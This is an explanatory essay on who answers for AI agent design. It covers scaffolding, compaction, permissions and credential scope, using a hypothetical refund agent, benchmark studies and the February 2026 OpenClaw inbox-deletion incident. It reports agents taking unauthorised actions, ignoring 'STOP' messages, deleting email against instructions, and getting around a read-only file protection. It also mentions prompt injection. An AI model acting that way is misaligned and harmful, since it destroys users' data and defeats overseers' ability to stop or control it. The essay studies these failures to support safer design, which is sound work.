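# Accountability for the design of AI agents: scaffolding, memory and tool access

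## What an agent designer decides, and what it means to answer for it

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. The model by itself takes in text and produces text. It needs the surrounding software to send an e-mail, change a database or recall a customer from last month. When an agent pays the wrong person or deletes the wrong file, somebody had already decided what the model would see, which tools it could call and what would stop it. Accountability for agent design concerns those decisions and the people who made them. "Designer" is used loosely here for anyone who makes such a decision, from an engineer at an AI company to a shop owner who ticks a box during installation.

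Engineers call the surrounding software scaffolding or, increasingly, the harness, but usage has not settled. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reserves "harness" for the part that runs the cycle of planning, acting and observing, and "scaffold" for the extra software that supplies tools and memory. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, uses "harness" for both. Scaffolding in the wide sense covers all of it, including the settings.

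### One turn of an agent

Most popular agents run on the same short loop. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) traces it in the source code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and reports the same core design in Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and others. The software sends the model some text. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Otherwise, it shows the reply to the user and waits.

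Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for developers who build agents on Claude Code, uses the example of a request to fix the failing tests in a file. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, and in the last, it sends the user a message. Every turn reflects several decisions that somebody made before the user typed anything.

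Each turn begins with the context, which is the text the model receives at that step. In Codex, the context includes general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a message about file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and finally the user's request (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). Each message also has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The designer therefore decides what goes into the context and how it ranks. The designer's choice of how to load a file also matters. Among the routes *Memorix* (2026) describes, one loads rule files automatically and in full before the loop starts, while ordinary files enter the context only when the agent opens them. A returns policy kept in a folder of documents may therefore never reach the model, whereas the model receives it every time if it is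 in a rule file.

The context also has a maximum size. When the history no longer fits, the software shortens or summarises it, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive this, and advises them to put lasting rules in a file that the software inserts again with every request. The full history may still be on disk, but Tirmazi and colleagues explain that summarising it afresh for each query would be too slow and expensive. For a history of 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a single summary would cost about $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take some 26 minutes just to write. So agents continue from the short version, and the next compaction works on the previous summary. The same researchers gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be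 whether an item was on the list. The answers afterwards were close to random guessing. Few working sessions depend on a list like that, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary instructions disappear. It does show that an agent can lose information even when the compaction service has been told what kind of question to expect.

Given its context, the model produces either a message or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Vishnyakova (2026) stresses in *Context Engineering* that the model only describes the call, and other software has to carry it out. The designer chooses the model and the form of the tools. A tool that takes an order number and refunds that order leaves less room for error than one that takes any account and any amount. Testing cannot remove all of the remaining uncertainty. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large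 language models* that each output is one sample from a range of possible continuations, so the same context can yield a harmless request in one run and a harmful one in the next.

Permission rules determine whether an agent's requested action is carried out. Anthropic lets developers choose which tools run without approval, which require it and which are blocked. Of its six permission modes, the strictest denies anything not approved in advance, while the loosest runs nearly everything without asking and is recommended by Anthropic only for isolated environments. After a denial, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach. Products differ in their protections in ways a buyer would hardly notice. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, Codex runs commands inside a restricted area of the computer, while in Claude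 Code that protection has to be switched on.

A designer can enforce a rule in the software or only state it in the prompt. An approval gate in the software holds an action until a person permits it. If the prompt merely tells the model to ask first, nothing stops the model from acting without asking. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) offers a small comparison of two agents. One, CodeScribe, had its limits built into the software. The other, which ran on Claude Code, had unrestricted access, and its limits were stated in the prompt. This second agent often exceeded its limit of 30 iterations and once reached 67. The agents also handled memory differently, which complicates comparing their efficiency but hardly explains the overrun, since the software had no means of stopping the second agent at 30.

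Then the tool runs, usually with a credential, which is a key or token that proves to another system that the caller may act. The credential's scope is the set of operations it allows. The system that checks the key has no access to the prompt, so an instruction to keep refunds small does not limit a key that can refund any sum. Designers can also set operational boundaries, such as a closed test environment, a network restriction or a spending cap. These sometimes cover less than their names suggest. Bolin notes that Codex's restricted area applies only to the command-line tool that comes with Codex, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

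The software adds the result to the history, and the loop starts again. Someone has decided how much of a long result to keep. If the result is a web page or a stranger's e-mail, it now sits in the same context as the designer's instructions. Liu lists as one of the main risks that the model will treat such outside text as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. Someone has also decided whether to keep the trajectory, the ordered record of what the agent was shown, what it produced and what its tools returned. Without it, nobody can reconstruct a failure later. Liu reports that every agent in the comparison had some limit on the number of iterations. In Anthropic's kit for developers, however, the caps on turns and on spending both default to "no limit", so they apply only if a developer sets them.

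Last, the software may write something to memory. Lin distinguishes three things that people conflate as "memory": what training left in the model's weights, what is currently in the context, and what the product stores outside the model and later puts back into the context. The weights do not change while people use the model, so an agent that seems to have learned a customer's habits has saved a note that the software put back into the context. (In what follows, "memory" means only this outside store.) The designer decides what the agent may save, who can correct it and when it goes back into the context. In the CodeScribe comparison, a note from one run of the Claude Code agent led a later run to skip a whole directory, which saved effort, but a mistaken note would have reached the later run in the same way.

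*Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a working agent as a set of decisions about context, made "at different times, often by different hands". Because the decisions are spread out in this way, every question of accountability for agents is difficult. But not all of the decisions are about context. For example, what a payment key can do is set on the payment company's server, regardless of what the model reads.

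### One mailbox, two configurations

The owner of a hypothetical online lamp shop wants an agent to deal with customers who write in for refunds. The returns policy, which the software places in every context, promises a refund for any lamp that arrives damaged, and only for that lamp. Two versions of the agent use the same model.

In the drafting version the agent has two tools. One looks up an order by its number and the other saves a draft reply, which a clerk reads and sends. The agent keeps nothing between e-mails.

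The paid version sends replies itself. It has a key from the shop's payment company that lets it refund any order, and it keeps notes on each customer, which the software loads whenever that customer writes again. The owner has added the line "Ask me before refunding more than £50" to the prompt.

A customer writes that order 4471, for two lamps at £40 each, arrived with a cracked shade. Suppose the model wrongly treats both lamps as broken, and the drafting agent saves a reply that promises £80. The clerk has the order on her screen, but she may miss the mistake if this is the fortieth draft of the day. If she sends the reply, the shop has made a promise in writing, so an agent that can only produce words can still cost its owner money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin cites, a tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the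 chatbot could bear separate responsibility.

With the paying agent, the same misreading produces a request to refund £80. The model may follow the prompt and ask the owner first. If it doesn't, no gate stops the payment, the payment company's server accepts the valid key, and the refund goes through. The paying agent can also go wrong after a correct reading. If it rightly refunds £40 but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the history won't show the refund, and the next turn may produce a second one. For this kind of case, Liu recommends building tools so that repeating a request has no second effect.

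The notes can also cause errors that appear later. The agent may record that this customer received two broken lamps, and months later the model may treat that note as established fact. Or a customer may write, "for your files", that the shop has agreed to refund her without returns. If the agent saves that sentence, her claim becomes part of the information that the shop's own software gives the model.

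The paying version has some advantages. Its notes could show that a customer has reported the same cracked shade three times, which the drafting agent cannot see. It also saves the clerk time, which is presumably why the owner wanted it. The versions differ in how many people have a chance to catch an error before it does harm.

### The people around the agent

The shop's owner did not build all of this. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists seven kinds of actor who may be liable for what an agent does or may be harmed by it. The paper came out of meetings between March and May 2026 of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including academics, private lawyers and staff of Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table applies the list to the lamp shop and includes some of the errors that the group's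 working document attributes to each actor.

| Actor | What the actor does | In the lamp shop | What the actor can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains and supplies the language model | The AI company whose model reads the e-mails | Flawed training data, weak content filters |
| Tooling provider | Supplies tools that agents call | The payment company, if it offers refunds as a tool | Faulty tools, access wider than the task needs |
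| Platform provider | Runs a platform for building agents | The service on which a software firm built the agent | Harmful components on the platform, settings that do not carry over into the agent |
| System provider | Builds the agent from model, scaffolding and tools | The software firm that sells the refund agent | Design flaws, poor security |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own purposes | The shop | An unsuitable use, no monitoring or testing |
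| End user | Instructs the agent, watches it, approves its actions | The clerk | Approval without the required check |
| Third party | Feels the effects without running the agent | The customer | Wrong information that leads the agent astray |

The parties on this list that know more about how the agent will be used have less control over the model. The shop knows its lamps and its customers but cannot alter the model, while the model developer can shape the model's general behavior but has little idea that anyone will use it to refund lamps. Neither is well placed to see how the notes, the key and the model will work together, and IMDA observes that a model developer will not have tested such combinations.

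The paper calls its categories archetypes, and one organisation can fit several. OpenAI is both a model developer and a system provider because it trains models and supplies Codex. If the lamp shop had written its own scaffolding, it would have been both system provider and deployer, and it alone would have been responsible for a missing approval gate.

People who configure an agent for themselves are harder to classify. The Singapore group considered whether a consumer who sets her own agent's goals and limits should count as a deployer, and on the whole preferred to call her a user. For Vishnyakova, writing about companies, whoever sets the agent's goal, configures it and answers for the result counts as an operator. Their purposes differ, since the Singapore group was deciding what the law should expect of a layperson. But a person who connects her mailbox to an agent at home makes the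 same decision about credential scope as an engineer at a software firm. Calling her a user does not make the decision less significant, although it may well affect how much care one can fairly demand of her.

Vishnyakova also holds that a company that owns an agent is accountable for the agent's actions, because the company sets its policies and access rights. That works for an agent built in-house, but less well for an off-the-shelf one, where, by her own account, the vendor decides how to compress the history and which tools exist. The lamp shop chose the key but never saw the compaction instructions that may have dropped the £50 rule.

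### Causing a harm and answering for it

Suppose the paying agent has refunded £80 where it owed £40. "Who is responsible?" could mean four different things.

It could be a question about causes. The shop would still have its £40 if the model had not made its misreading, if there had been an approval gate, if the key had been narrower in scope, or if the owner had not used an agent. A clearer e-mail from the customer might also have prevented the mistake. Too many people contributed to the loss for causation alone to settle who should answer for it.

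Moral responsibility is narrower. On most ordinary views, whether someone deserves blame depends on what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted differently. The customer helped to cause the loss but did nothing wrong. The owner is more to blame if she skipped a page about limits on the key than if a salesman told her the agent always asks first.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to others and to bear consequences for it. It comes with a position, so it can fall on people who deserve no blame. A manager who joined the shop last week, for example, may have to explain the refund to the owner. The consequences can include a software firm losing a customer or an engineer losing a job, even if no court is involved. An agent cannot take over this duty. It can produce text that looks like an explanation, but it has nothing to lose if the explanation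 is bad. The Singapore group likewise says that agents are not legal persons and cannot meaningfully answer for harm.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty for harm. It may rest on a contract, on negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or, in some areas, on strict liability, which needs no proof of fault. Liability doesn't always match blame, since a disclaimer may protect a firm that was plainly careless in building its product, and a firm that did everything right may still be strictly liable. Contracts also tend to bind only the parties to them, so a customer usually cannot enforce an agreement between the lamp shop and its software firm.

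Because these four don't always occur together, understanding an incident takes more than one question. Six are enough for most incidents: what the agent could observe and do, who chose that, what those people could foresee, who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, who bore the loss, and what changed afterwards.

Agents often fail in ways that nobody predicted in detail, but the law seldom requires such detailed foresight. IMDA explains that in negligence it is generally enough that the type of harm was foreseeable, even if the manner was not. The owner of the lamp shop could have foreseen that an agent with a payment key would eventually pay the wrong amount, even though she could not have guessed that a cracked shade in order 4471 would cause the model's error.

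The question of who could most easily have prevented the harm comes from the economic study of accidents. Setting a limit on the key might have taken the owner two minutes. Adding an approval gate might have taken the software firm a few days and protected all of its customers. Perhaps no one can train a model never to misread an order. These comparisons look clearer in hindsight, because the two-minute fix is obvious only to someone who knows it exists, and the software firm knew that better than the shop did. Whoever could have acted most easily also did not necessarily have a duty to act. Still, the comparison helps identify who had a practical option.

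Whoever first bears the loss often keeps bearing it. The shop is £40 short, and proving which of several companies was at fault would cost far more than that. A repair is some evidence of what the people closest to the failure thought caused it, though they may have picked the repair that was quickest to announce. If the shop only puts a sterner sentence in the prompt, the agent can still use its key to refund any order in full.

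## The same model in different scaffolding: what the experiments show

The lamp shop is invented, but researchers test the idea behind it by keeping the model fixed, changing the software around it and comparing the results. Most of these experiments measure how often an agent completes its task. A smaller, newer group measures how often an agent does something nobody authorised.

### Task success

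*WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings from e-mailed instructions or getting undocumented code to run. Each task ran in an isolated container with real tools and took about eight minutes and more than 20 tool calls on average. The researchers ran four models in the personal assistants OpenClaw and Hermes Agent and in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The scores are percentages.

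| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 50.7 |
| GLM 5 | 42.6 | 31.0 | 38.9 | 46.4 |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2 | 29.9 | 35.3 | 48.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8 | 32.0 | 35.8 | 37.1 |

GPT-5.4 did best in Codex, made by the same company, and the other three models did best in Hermes Agent. MiniMax M2.7 ranked second of the four in Claude Code but last in Hermes Agent, so a buyer who tested the models in only one product could easily misjudge how they would compare in another.

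Differences of a point or two mean little here, because three repeat runs of GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The paper gives no such figure for the other products. Part of the gap also reflects speed, since agents in Claude Code more often ran out of time before producing anything to grade. A longer time limit might have changed the results.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, varied one part of the scaffolding. A "skill" is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the software offers the model for a certain kind of work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such skills, reports the benchmark's earlier result, in which skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6% over 86 tasks and seven combinations of model and scaffolding. The current version, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations, reports a rise from 33.9% to 50.5%.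 Task selection probably inflated both gains, since reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the test conditions. Although the average rose, agents did worse with skills on 16 of 84 tasks in the earlier version. When agents wrote their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with none, partly because some of what they wrote was confidently wrong.

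The same skill files can also help a model more in one product than in another. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of the tasks in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent. With skills, it passed 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used agents to redesign the scaffolding around GPT-5.4, starting from a single tool for running commands. After each round of tasks, one agent analysed the trajectories and another edited the prompts, tools, memory and control code. After ten rounds, the score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, or six to seven more tasks. Adding only the stored lessons raised the score to 75.3%, while adding only the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. The three helpful parts gained a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but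 the full set gained only 7.3. The researchers attributed this to several parts prompting the same re-checks and using up the agent's turns.

The main weakness is that the redesign was tuned and scored on the same 89 tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, divided a corrected version of the benchmark into 55 tasks for tuning and selection and 34 that the redesigning agent never saw. GPT-5.4 scored 72.1% on the unseen tasks both before and after the redesign. This wasn't an exact repeat, because their procedure ran for five rounds instead of ten and left out a component that imports ideas from outside code. But Lin and colleagues' own finished scaffolding raised the score by only 0.4 points on a different benchmark. The rise to 77.0% is therefore weak evidence for a generally better design. Wang and colleagues did find large gains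 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, where redesigning the scaffolding for each game raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3% to 77.5%.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports the model's scores on the same games in two kinds of scaffolding. In the first, called Standard, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the second, the Provider Adapter, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. With reasoning length set to "max", the model scored 62.7% in Standard and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. At "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings.

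OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise. The Standard software discarded the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, though ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point the same way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that widely repeated coverage, including TNW's own, overlooked the difference in software and compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard version. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep that version, because it compares all models under the same minimal conditions. But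 a company that has to answer for an agent needs to know how the model performs in the scaffolding the company uses.

### Small errors over long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a task takes 100 steps. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. Now suppose the designer adds a check that catches and repairs nine errors in ten. Each step then fails one time in 1,000, and the chance of success rises to about 90%. If the designer also lets the agent run for 1,000 steps, the chance of success falls back to about 37%.

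Real tasks depart from all of these assumptions. Agents often notice a failed command and try again, and many errors are harmless, so 37% is too low. Errors also come in clusters. If a single misunderstanding at the start decided every later step, 99% of runs would contain no error and the remaining 1% would be wrong throughout. The same model, checking the work from the same context, would probably repeat the misunderstanding. The check must also happen before the lamp shop's agent issues a refund, because no later step can simply call it back. The percentages show that a designer can change the risk a great deal by changing the length of a task or adding a check, without changing the model, but they are not forecasts for any real agent. Liu lists the build-up of small errors over long chains of action among the risks that belong to scaffolding.

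### Unauthorised actions

The same model can fail at similar rates in two different setups but in different ways. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran the model GLM in ZCode, its maker's own product, and in Inspect, a framework for testing models. In one version of the test cases, GLM acted too early 66% of the time in ZCode and 29% in Inspect. It failed to act at all 1% of the time in ZCode and 37% in Inspect. The total failure rate was nearly the same. In the lamp shop, the ZCode agent would more often pay refunds before checking the order, and the Inspect agent would more often leave customers without an answer.

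Few studies hold the model fixed and count unauthorised actions, and all are recent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents harmless programming tasks and recorded actions beyond the request, such as cleaning up more than the user had asked. With three models in Claude Code, the rate of such actions was 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points higher without the text about what the user had consented to.

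*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) kept the permissions and the task the same and varied how the software presented an action against another agent. When the software did not list the action, none of the three models took it in any of twelve conditions with 52 runs each, even though the tool was always available. Zero in 52 is still compatible with a true rate of a few percent. In one condition where the action was listed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it in all 52 runs. A designer could easily see such a list as a convenience for the model without considering it a safety decision.

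Written rules work better with some models than with others. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested agents on tasks obstructed by a read-only file. Without a rule, they tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of cases. When a project instruction told them not to edit such files or change their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 cases. In one case, it unlocked the file, reread the rule and then put its change somewhere else. A firm that switches to a cheaper model and keeps its prompt may therefore lose a safeguard it had tested and found reliable.

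Tool access raises a similar problem. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, ToolPrivBench, models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and did so more often after a temporary failure. Anyone who supplies a powerful tool just in case can therefore expect the agent to use it even when it isn't needed.

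Added protection can also fail to make agents safer. When Ding and colleagues added popular skills to their agents, including three meant for security, scores on the ten safety tasks fell by 9.4 points for GLM 5 and 10.9 for MiniMax M2.7, or about one task each. Scores for the other two models hardly changed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which used far more data (six models and 60,112 observations), found that the rate of safe responses depended on the scaffolding and that the effect varied widely between benchmarks. But it graded responses to test cases and did not measure actual harm, such as a lost database. The studies of unauthorised actions come closer to measuring real harm, although they too count events in test environments rather than actual losses.

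### From cause to blame

The people who design scaffolding help cause what an agent does. The best evidence for this comes from the experiments with the consent text and the listed action, because each changed only one thing. Whole products differ in their prompts, tools and handling of time all at once, so comparing them can show that the product affected the agent's behavior but not which design decision was responsible.

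*SNARE* (2026) tested four coding products with five models each, running each pair 500 times. The choice of product accounted for 56.1% of the variation in how often agents took unauthorised actions, and the interaction between product and model accounted for another 23.1%. The 56.1% is a share of variation, so a court can't use it as the designers' share of responsibility.

How much of the variation a factor explains depends on what the researchers chose to compare. If all four products had shared one dangerous default setting, that setting would have explained none of the variation, even if it had helped cause every unauthorised action. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found that the mix of actions differed at least 59 times more between scaffoldings than between two versions of a model. But the two versions were closely related, and unrelated models might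 have differed far more.

Because models and scaffolding interact, their contributions to a result can't always be separated. MiMo V2 Pro trails GPT-5.4 by 18.5 points in Claude Code but by only 2.6 in Hermes Agent, so there is no single answer to how much of its poor result in Claude Code is due to the model. The same problem arises in the 13 cases in which Kimi K3 got around the file protection despite the rule. The other two models never did so under the same rule, so a different model would probably have prevented all 13. Software that blocked permission changes would have prevented them too. Each party could have prevented all of the harm, so any percentage split between them would be arbitrary. This interaction also complicates any proposal to approve models and scaffolding separately.

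Averages are even less informative about a particular incident. In *From Evidence to Action*, a Qwen model attempted 570 cases in both Qwen Code and Inspect. It succeeded on 75 cases only in Qwen Code and on 59 others only in Inspect. Its overall results were close, but the choice of product decided the outcome in nearly a quarter of the cases. An investigator would have to examine the incident itself, for example by rerunning it with one component changed.

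There is also a little evidence on how well the effects of a scaffolding change can be predicted. Lin and colleagues had an agent redesign scaffolding and predict the effects of its edits. It named about half of the tasks its changes would fix but only 11% of those they would break. Human engineers may do better, but the result gives reason to doubt that whoever makes a useful change can also foresee what it will damage, and to expect them to test for that damage.

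### The objection from better models

The effect of scaffolding may be temporary, because much scaffolding exists to make up for weaknesses in models, and the models keep improving. In ARC Prize's Standard scaffolding, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. The redesigned scaffolding of Lin and colleagues added 10.1 points for the weaker DeepSeek V4 Flash but only 2.3 for GPT-5.4 at two of its reasoning settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command tool and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks a model can solve at all.

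The objection may well prove right eventually about scaffolding that helps a model do its work, but it isn't right yet. Astra still gained 36 points at its highest reasoning setting when the software preserved its reasoning and compacted its history. Liu reports that forgotten state, mishandled credentials and repeated actions persisted as models became stronger, but that evidence only runs to early 2026.

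The objection is much weaker against the parts of scaffolding that set limits, such as the scope of the lamp shop's payment key. A better model may misuse the key less often, but owners are also likely to give it longer tasks and wider access. A better model also depends on the software for its information. If compaction drops the £50 rule, a very capable model might infer that the owner would want to be asked about large sums, but it could not work out the limit she had set.

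## The deleted inbox of February 2026: a lost instruction and the limits of human approval

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how an agent had started deleting her e-mail against her instructions. The story spread quickly because her field, alignment, is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, in Yue's case a Mac mini, and talk to through messaging apps.

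Yue had tried the agent for weeks on her "toy inbox". While it was archiving old mail from some of her accounts, she told it to check her main inbox too, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she said so. Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced her posts on his blog and transcribed the screenshots, which include a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

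The date of the deletion is less certain than the date of the post, though the cut-off in the command suggests 15 February or later. Reports also disagree about the damage. Goldman (2026), in Fortune, wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox. TechBriefly reported more than 200 deleted messages without giving a source, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete. The closest to a first-hand figure comes from the agent's later message, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, in which the agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". This is the model's own description, not a count from the mail server. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while and archived ones indefinitely, so the permanent loss may have been much smaller than the headlines suggest.

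### How the instruction could disappear

Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. She did not claim that this account was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to another user, who had suggested that some standing instruction to be proactive might be to blame. She said that she had already deleted all the ones she could find, that perhaps she had missed one, and that she had not figured that part out yet. The agent later told her that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. That is little evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction. The saved transcript, including the summary the agent was working from, would be much better evidence.

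Her explanation is plausible. Shortly before the incident, OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026) described how the software summarised the older part of a conversation and kept recent messages intact. Yue's instruction would have entered the context as one short chat message. The agent then listed and read her mail, and the software added each result below her message. By the time the context was nearly full, her message was among the oldest text, and the recent text that the software kept intact was mostly mail.

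A model then summarised the rest. Such a summary is meant to let the work continue, so it concentrates on the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. "Suggest what to delete, but wait" can easily become "clean up the inbox". On the next turn, the model has a cleaning task, a list of candidates and a tool that can delete them, but no instruction to wait before using it, and later compactions cannot restore that instruction.

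The problem probably didn't appear in the toy inbox because compaction never ran there. If an average message takes 500 tokens and compaction starts at 100,000, the agent can read about 200 messages before anything is summarised. A trial on an inbox of 50 messages would not trigger compaction, however many weeks it lasted. Yue had tested whether the agent would obey an instruction in its context, but not what it would do after compaction removed that instruction.

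### How often rules are lost

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the case with an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b. They told it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards the researchers sent a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted mail in 30 sessions. The message may have prompted some deletions by itself, because the agent received it only after compaction. But the agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had dropped the rule, and in only 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it.

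The same researchers inserted 15 different rules into long histories and found that the summarising methods they tested kept 17% of them on average. On one set of histories, up to about 90% of the rules survived at 10,000 tokens, but the share fell as the histories grew to 100,000. So even if Yue's small mailbox had triggered compaction, her instruction would have had a better chance of surviving there than in the large one.

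In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on tasks such as e-mailing a contract to an outside lawyer when a company rule forbade it. No model broke the rule when it was in view, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of cases. The increase was 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, and 6 points for general norms, such as not destroying a production database. Models' training already discourages them from breaking general norms, but Yue's rule was of the first kind. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so the 30% figure does not predict how often real products would break rules. Raising the summary limit from 15 words to 300 reduced violations from 28% to 7%.

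A developer who judges compaction by ordinary performance tests may see few signs that users' restrictions are disappearing. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), task scores barely changed when the software compacted earlier, but about one in three rules was missing after the first compaction and two in three after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

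Instructions can also weaken in long, unsummarised contexts. Chen cites two studies from 2025, in which Hong, Troynikov and Huber described a general decline they called "context rot", and Hadeliya and colleagues found that agents' refusals became unstable. In the restaged inbox, however, the agent obeyed until compaction at 100,000 tokens, which suggests that the summary was the greater danger in such cases.

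### Four possible safeguards

After the incident, the agent wrote Yue's rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that its contents effectively survive compaction, unlike an instruction in the chat. But a file on disk only helps if the software puts it back into the context. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper by the builders of another agent, reports that rules loaded at the start of a session were no longer in the history after compaction. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 45 points for a rule supplied as a memory entry, almost as much as for one typed by the user. It had no such effect on a rule in the system message, which the software carried over unchanged. Reinserting the rule after every compaction eliminated violations and took about 47 tokens.

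Wang and colleagues, however, found that the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions when they repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. This may be because the summary had already changed the task to deleting mail. Keeping the rule in a permanent file makes the model more likely to follow it, but doesn't guarantee it.

Gmail, the service Yue used, offers programs read-only access, which would have prevented the deletions regardless of what the summary left out. The agent could still have written every suggestion she asked for. This would have been less convenient, because Yue would have had to delete the messages herself or grant wider access once she had approved the list. She also wanted the agent to archive mail in other accounts, so she would have needed different permissions for different mailboxes.

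OpenClaw already had an approval gate for commands. Its *Exec approvals* (2026), documentation from 21 February, describes a check on the computer where the agent runs its commands, with user approval as an option. OpenClaw later documented a setting under which that computer never prompts the user. A gate that covered Yue's mail commands would have held the deletions until she approved them. But many of an agent's commands are harmless searches, and a user who has to approve every search will soon stop reading the requests. A better gate would require approval only for deletions and show which messages the agent is about to delete.

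The fourth safeguard, a stop command that works outside the conversation, also existed, but Yue didn't use the right words. Judging by the project's code, OpenClaw recognised "/stop" and six plain words ("stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt"), but only if the message contained nothing else. "Stop" would have worked, but "STOP OPENCLAW" apparently did not. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added that phrase and "stop don't do anything". A test in the same change still confirmed that "do not do that" would not stop the agent, but the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) list that phrase as well. The release came about two days after Yue's post. The notes do not name her, but the match with her three messages is unlikely to be a coincidence.

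Strict matching makes sense because "stop the newsletters" is an ordinary request to a mail agent. A button avoids the ambiguity. The command also has to work whatever the software is doing. According to the Openclaw Newsletter, a fix from around June 2026 addressed a fault that stopped "/stop" from working during a long compaction the user had started manually. Even a perfect stop command needs somebody to be watching. If Yue had been asleep, only the narrower key or the approval gate would have reliably protected her mail.

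The maintainers have also since changed compaction to better preserve users' instructions. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Compaction*, when a history is too long to summarise whole, the software reserves a quarter of the summariser's input for the user's older messages, because these contain requests and corrections. By default, it also checks the summary for missing requests. If the necessary facts still don't fit, it falls back on a method the maintainers call "deliberately lossy" and warns the user.

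### Whether approval makes the approver responsible

Even if the gate had been on and Yue had clicked "approve", the click might not show that the deletion was her decision. That depends on how people approve requests in practice, and the most detailed figures on this come from Claude Code.

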